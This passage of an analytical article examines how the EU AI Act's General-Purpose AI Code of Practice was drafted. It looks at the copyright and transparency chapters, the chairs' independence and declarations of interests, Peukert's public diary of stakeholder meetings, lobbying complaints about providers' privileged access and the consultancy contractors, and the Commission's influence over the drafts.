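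The pair sometimes dropped a rule entirely. For example, they proposed that providers check the copyright status of datasets obtained from third parties, but deleted this after every category of stakeholder criticized it. The French Senate also sent an opinion on the draft copyright section, and the European Commission replied that it had passed the opinion to the experts before they finished.

COMMUNIA was disappointed by the disclosure rules and wrote that the final version had left behind "all public disclosure commitments". This slightly overstated the change. The chapter only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but they do commit to publishing information about their crawlers and about how they identify and respect rights reservations, and to offering rightsholders automatic notice of updates.

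### No coordinating chair, and a template from the AI Office

The coordinating chair was supposed to keep the drafts coherent and consolidate them across the four groups, but the AI Office never filled the post. Peukert is certain that this contributed to the fragmentation. The chairs' own admission about the second draft supports him, because making the parts fit was the coordinator's job.

It can't be the whole explanation. The Act already separated the three subjects, and according to Peukert, the AI Office worked constantly with the chairs on consistency. A coordinator could have made the styles more consistent and perhaps kept a common document in the final version, but it's less clear what they would have changed in the content of Working Group 1's two chapters, which overlap very little.

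The training-content summary is a more consequential departure, although the call had already reserved the template for the AI Office. Article 56 lists the summary among the subjects for a code of practice, but the AI Office wrote the template itself, with no contribution from the working group. The Office presented its preliminary ideas to the participants once and invited written comments.

Every provider is legally required to complete and publish the template, but a provider can decline to sign the Code and comply in some other way. The template would have been voluntary too if the four chairs had written it as part of the Code.

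It also divided the information that rightsholders receive. Rightsholders who want to find out whether a company used their work need to know both what went into the training data and how the company's crawlers treated reservations. The AI Office controlled the first, and the copyright pair, Peukert and Castets-Renard, controlled the second. The pair could only note in a recital that their measures were "complementary" to a template "to be provided by the AI Office". The AI Office had still not released the final template when COMMUNIA assessed the pair's finished chapter on 21 July 2025.

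## How independence was protected and questioned, 2024 to 2026

The call's independence condition mainly targeted outside interests, to keep anyone from drafting rules for an industry while taking its money. But the four also worked under the AI Office, which would help decide whether the finished Code was adequate, so a chair with no ties to any company could still write what the Commission wanted. Most public criticism concerned companies, while the best evidence about the Commission comes from Peukert and his university.

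### The declarations of interests

The AI Office's two main safeguards against companies' influence were the candidates' declarations of interests and the promised minutes of the provider workshops.

The AI Office had left open whether it would publish the declarations, and apparently it never did. The public got a short biography of each chair instead. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the chairs met the condition, because they can't see whether any of the four declared, say, a research grant from a provider or past advice to a publisher, or how the AI Office assessed it. The campaign groups that later complained about the process did not accuse any of the four of a conflict of interest.

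An access-to-documents request might settle the matter, although the Commission could refuse on privacy grounds. The December 2025 request on AsktheEU did not cover the declarations.

### Peukert's list of meetings

Peukert added his own safeguard by keeping a public diary of his private meetings with providers and other stakeholders. They often asked the chairs for such meetings, and the AI Office encouraged these, according to Goethe University Frankfurt. Several of the conversations produced useful clarifications, but Peukert saw a risk of undue influence and of damage to his reputation.

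The list on Goethe University Frankfurt's website has 34 entries, from 8 November 2024 to 27 June 2025. Six are conference talks or lectures, which are not really lobbying, so the table also has a count without them.

| Group | All entries | Without talks and lectures | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 9 | 9 | OpenAI (twice), Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney |
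| Rightsholders | 6 | 5 | The news agency dpa (twice), Getty Images, music publishers, scientific publishers, a German authors' alliance |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | Germany (twice), Finland, Italy |
| Researchers | 7 | 4 | European Copyright Society (three times), university and institute researchers |
| Others | 6 | 4 | Business associations, think tanks, a Greek copyright body, a trademark conference |
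| Unclear | 2 | 2 | Online discussions on 16 January and 16 April 2025 |
| Total | 34 | 28 | |

Some of the sorting is debatable. Adobe develops image models but also licenses stock photographs, and one could count Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, with the providers.

Peukert had nine private conversations with providers and five with rightsholders. The gap arose between the second and third drafts, when he met six providers and two rightsholders, Getty Images and dpa. After the third draft he met three of each. The organisation that appears most often is his own scholarly society, the European Copyright Society. He discussed the first two drafts with its members, which looks like informal peer review.

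The only entries about the final version are with the governments of Germany, on 25 June, and Italy and Finland, on 27 June, about two weeks before publication. Member states sit on the AI Board, which had to assess the Code, so they had an obvious reason to want to see it early.

The count can't measure influence. Peukert met people who asked to meet him, so it partly reflects who had the staff to ask, and it excludes anyone he turned down. It also doesn't record how long a meeting lasted or whether he changed the text afterwards. One meeting with the International Confederation of Music Publishers may have represented more companies than several with individual providers. But the list omits the Commission's workshops, so it understates how often providers could speak to him.

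It is unclear whether Oliver, Bommasani or Castets-Renard kept a similar list. Without one, people outside the process cannot make even this rough count for the transparency chapter, and the count for the copyright chapter covers only one of its two drafters.

### The dispute over privileged access

At the end of April 2025, two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. They concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages and used them to weaken the Code.

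Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* is most convincing on who could talk to the chairs. Fifteen American companies were invited to the provider workshops, making up nearly half of the list. About 350 other organisations could not attend them. In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool. Participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or comment in writing during the meeting. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

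Google, by contrast, had complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. That was true of their numbers in the Plenary, but not of their time with the chairs.

The Commission rejected the groups' finding. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". This is hard to accept as stated, because the AI Office's own call had announced separate workshops for providers. The denial does fit the written comments, which everyone in the Plenary could send. Correspondence on AsktheEU puts the number of feedback forms on the first draft at about 354.

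Peukert defends the providers' privileged position by citing Article 56(3), which gives them a closer role in the drafting than civil society. He adds that providers are the only companies the rules bind and the only ones that can sign the code, and that they know the technology best. The chairs were also free to meet anyone else who asked.

The practical arguments are good, because the drafters of a voluntary code have to find out what companies can do and whether they will sign. The legal argument is weaker, because Article 56(3) permits the AI Office to involve providers more closely but doesn't require closed workshops. The AI Office had already interpreted the article broadly enough to let independent experts write the whole text, so it could have given rightsholders a workshop too.

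The promised minutes would have made the closed workshops easier to defend, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the excluded participants never received them. Some minutes seem to exist. When the Commission asked the researcher on AsktheEU to narrow his request to 15 documents, he based his list on the types of document it had told him it held. The list included five sets of workshop minutes. The Commission later sent three more replies with 17 attachments in all. Even if the minutes were among them, they came too late for anyone who wanted to answer the providers' arguments during the drafting.

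It is less clear whether the access changed the text. The groups' strongest example is the removal of large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of mandatory risks, which Google and Microsoft had requested in identical words. But that list is in the systemic-risk part of the Code, which the four did not write.

The report's copyright examples do concern Peukert and Castets-Renard. The third draft replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on third-party datasets with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had lobbied against the stricter version, and the change followed the weeks in which Peukert met six providers. However, the pair later dropped the measure after criticism from every category of stakeholder, so pressure from large companies can't fully explain what happened. The report is still right that copyright attracted unusual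 pressure. Business Europe, an employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter, and a non-profit representative said the industry's resistance on other subjects was "nothing compared to" its resistance on this one.

### The complaint about the contractors

The same two groups complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 about the Commission's choice of consultants, not about the chairs.

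Four weeks before the call, *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the AI Office would have an outside firm manage the drafting. The contract went to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet) reports that the complaint targeted the two consultancies. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The groups argued that, under its own rules, the Commission should have rejected bidders with such interests.

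Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants managed communications with stakeholders, prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. The consultants did not write the Code. But the chairs had hundreds of submissions and a few weeks per round, so they may have relied heavily on the summaries, and a biased summary could have affected a draft without any of the four knowing. The groups presented no evidence that this happened.

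Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, gave a more cautious assessment than the complaint did. He said that ties to technology firms were not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission had wide discretion in hiring consultants. But he thought the ties could be a political problem, and he wanted to know whether the consortium had declared them. The Commission had not answered the groups' follow-up questions when they complained, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

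Kroet mentions a precedent that supported them, a 2020 Ombudsman case about policy contracts for companies with a stake in the market. This is probably the case in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman criticises Commission following BlackRock contract inquiry*. The Commission had hired the investment company BlackRock for a study in an area where BlackRock had financial interests, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve its guidelines for assessing bidders.

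The Ombudsman has apparently not published an outcome of the 2025 complaint. A separate complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, about the organisations that write technical standards for the AI Act, did lead to a result, which the European Ombudsman reported in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). That case did not concern the Code's contractors or chairs.

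In 2026 the groups and two other organisations questioned an individual appointment, writing to the Commission about potential conflicts of interest of Jim Hagemann Snabe, its new AI envoy. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The groups' complaint about the Code named consultancies but none of the four chairs and vice-chairs.

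### The Commission's influence on the drafts

Peukert writes in his academic account of the process that the chairs did the drafting, "and not always in a way that was embraced" by the AI Office or the Commission. But his university, Goethe University Frankfurt, writes in an article about his work that the Commission's influence "can hardly be overstated". The chairs published no draft without first coordinating it with the Commission's hierarchy, which sometimes gave detailed feedback.

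The chairs decided what to propose, but the Commission could delay a draft or, at the end, refuse to find the Code adequate. The chairs could therefore win an argument on a particular measure, but they could not ignore an objection that the Commission was prepared to insist on. Peukert thinks the final text already reflected the "red lines" of all the key actors, because otherwise providers could hardly have signed it, and the authorities could hardly have approved it, within three weeks.

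The second draft shows a hint of disagreement between the AI Office and the chairs. The Office inserted a box suggesting that some of the chairs' text on systemic risk, which Working Group 1 did not write, might belong in the Office's guidelines instead. On copyright, Peukert reports only that the Office gave the chairs legal advice, sometimes together with the Commission's copyright unit. A copyright professor could argue with that unit on equal terms. Oliver and Bommasani, who are not lawyers, may have found legal advice harder to resist, though there is no public evidence either way.

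The Commission later described the Code as the work of 13 independent experts. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission also told Lagodinsky that it could not amend the energy exemption. But it had reviewed every draft before publication, so it had several chances to raise the exemption with Oliver and Bommasani, though outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Peukert sees a broader accountability problem. The chairs drafted the Code, the providers signed it, and the AI Office and the AI Board approved it. Nobody held a formal vote, and none of these groups controlled all three steps.

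The confidentiality declaration binds all 13 chairs for five years, until July 2030, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. It evidently allowed Peukert to publish his meetings and a general account of the process. But the public still does not know which sentences the Commission asked the chairs to change, what the chairs refused, or what the providers said in private, and this information would settle whether the chairs were independent.

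There are decent reasons for some secrecy. Providers may have shared confidential information about their models, and officials and experts argue more openly when they don't expect to be quoted in the press. But five years of secrecy is long for a text due for review every two years. It's also awkward that the AI Office must approve any exception, since a chair might want to describe the Office's own influence.

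### Later selections and the review of the Code

The Commission wrote much stricter rules when it recruited the AI Act's scientific panel in 2025. They fill most of the gaps in the 2024 call:

- **Disqualifying ties.** Candidates may not be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one, either when they apply or during their term.
- **Past interests.** A standard form covers the previous five years, including consultancy, unpaid posts, legal work and research funding, and also asks about current investments.
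- **Changes.** Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who no longer meets the independence requirements.
- **Publication.** The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) promises that members' declarations "will be made publicly available", along with their CVs.

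The strict ban covers only ties to AI providers. A copyright scholar under contract to a publisher would instead have to pass the more general impartiality test, so the published declaration would matter more than the ban for a group like the copyright pair.

Strict rules also shrink the pool of candidates. Zenner (2025) argues in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the best AI researchers often have some contact with industry, such as grants or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He would accept this if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. That is reasonable for a panel of 60, but it would not have worked for Working Group 1, where two people wrote each chapter and one conflicted drafter would have been half the team. Zenner also attributes a large part of the Code's adoption to its vice-chairs' hands-on expertise and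 "countless hours", though he doesn't single out Bommasani or Castets-Renard.

The AI Office announced that it would draft its next code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, through essentially the same process as the first. Peukert takes this as a sign that the Office considered the first one a success. The similar process suggests that another team of outside experts will serve as chairs, but not necessarily that the selection criteria will be the same. It also doesn't show whether the Office adopted the scientific panel's rules on declarations.

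The general-purpose Code is due for review at least every two years, so the first review should come by July 2027, counting from publication. The AI Office does not appear to have announced who will draft any changes. The four chairs and vice-chairs have no obvious right to do so, since Peukert says his term as co-chair ended in July 2025, and his university describes him as an observer since then.

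The choice of drafters will matter because the Code may stay in use for some time. It is meant to serve until a harmonised standard exists, and the Commission had not requested one when Peukert wrote his account. A correction to the energy exemption, for instance, may have to wait for the review. New drafters would probably start while the confidentiality declaration still bound the previous four, so the new drafters would need the AI Office's written approval to learn from them why a passage is worded as it is.
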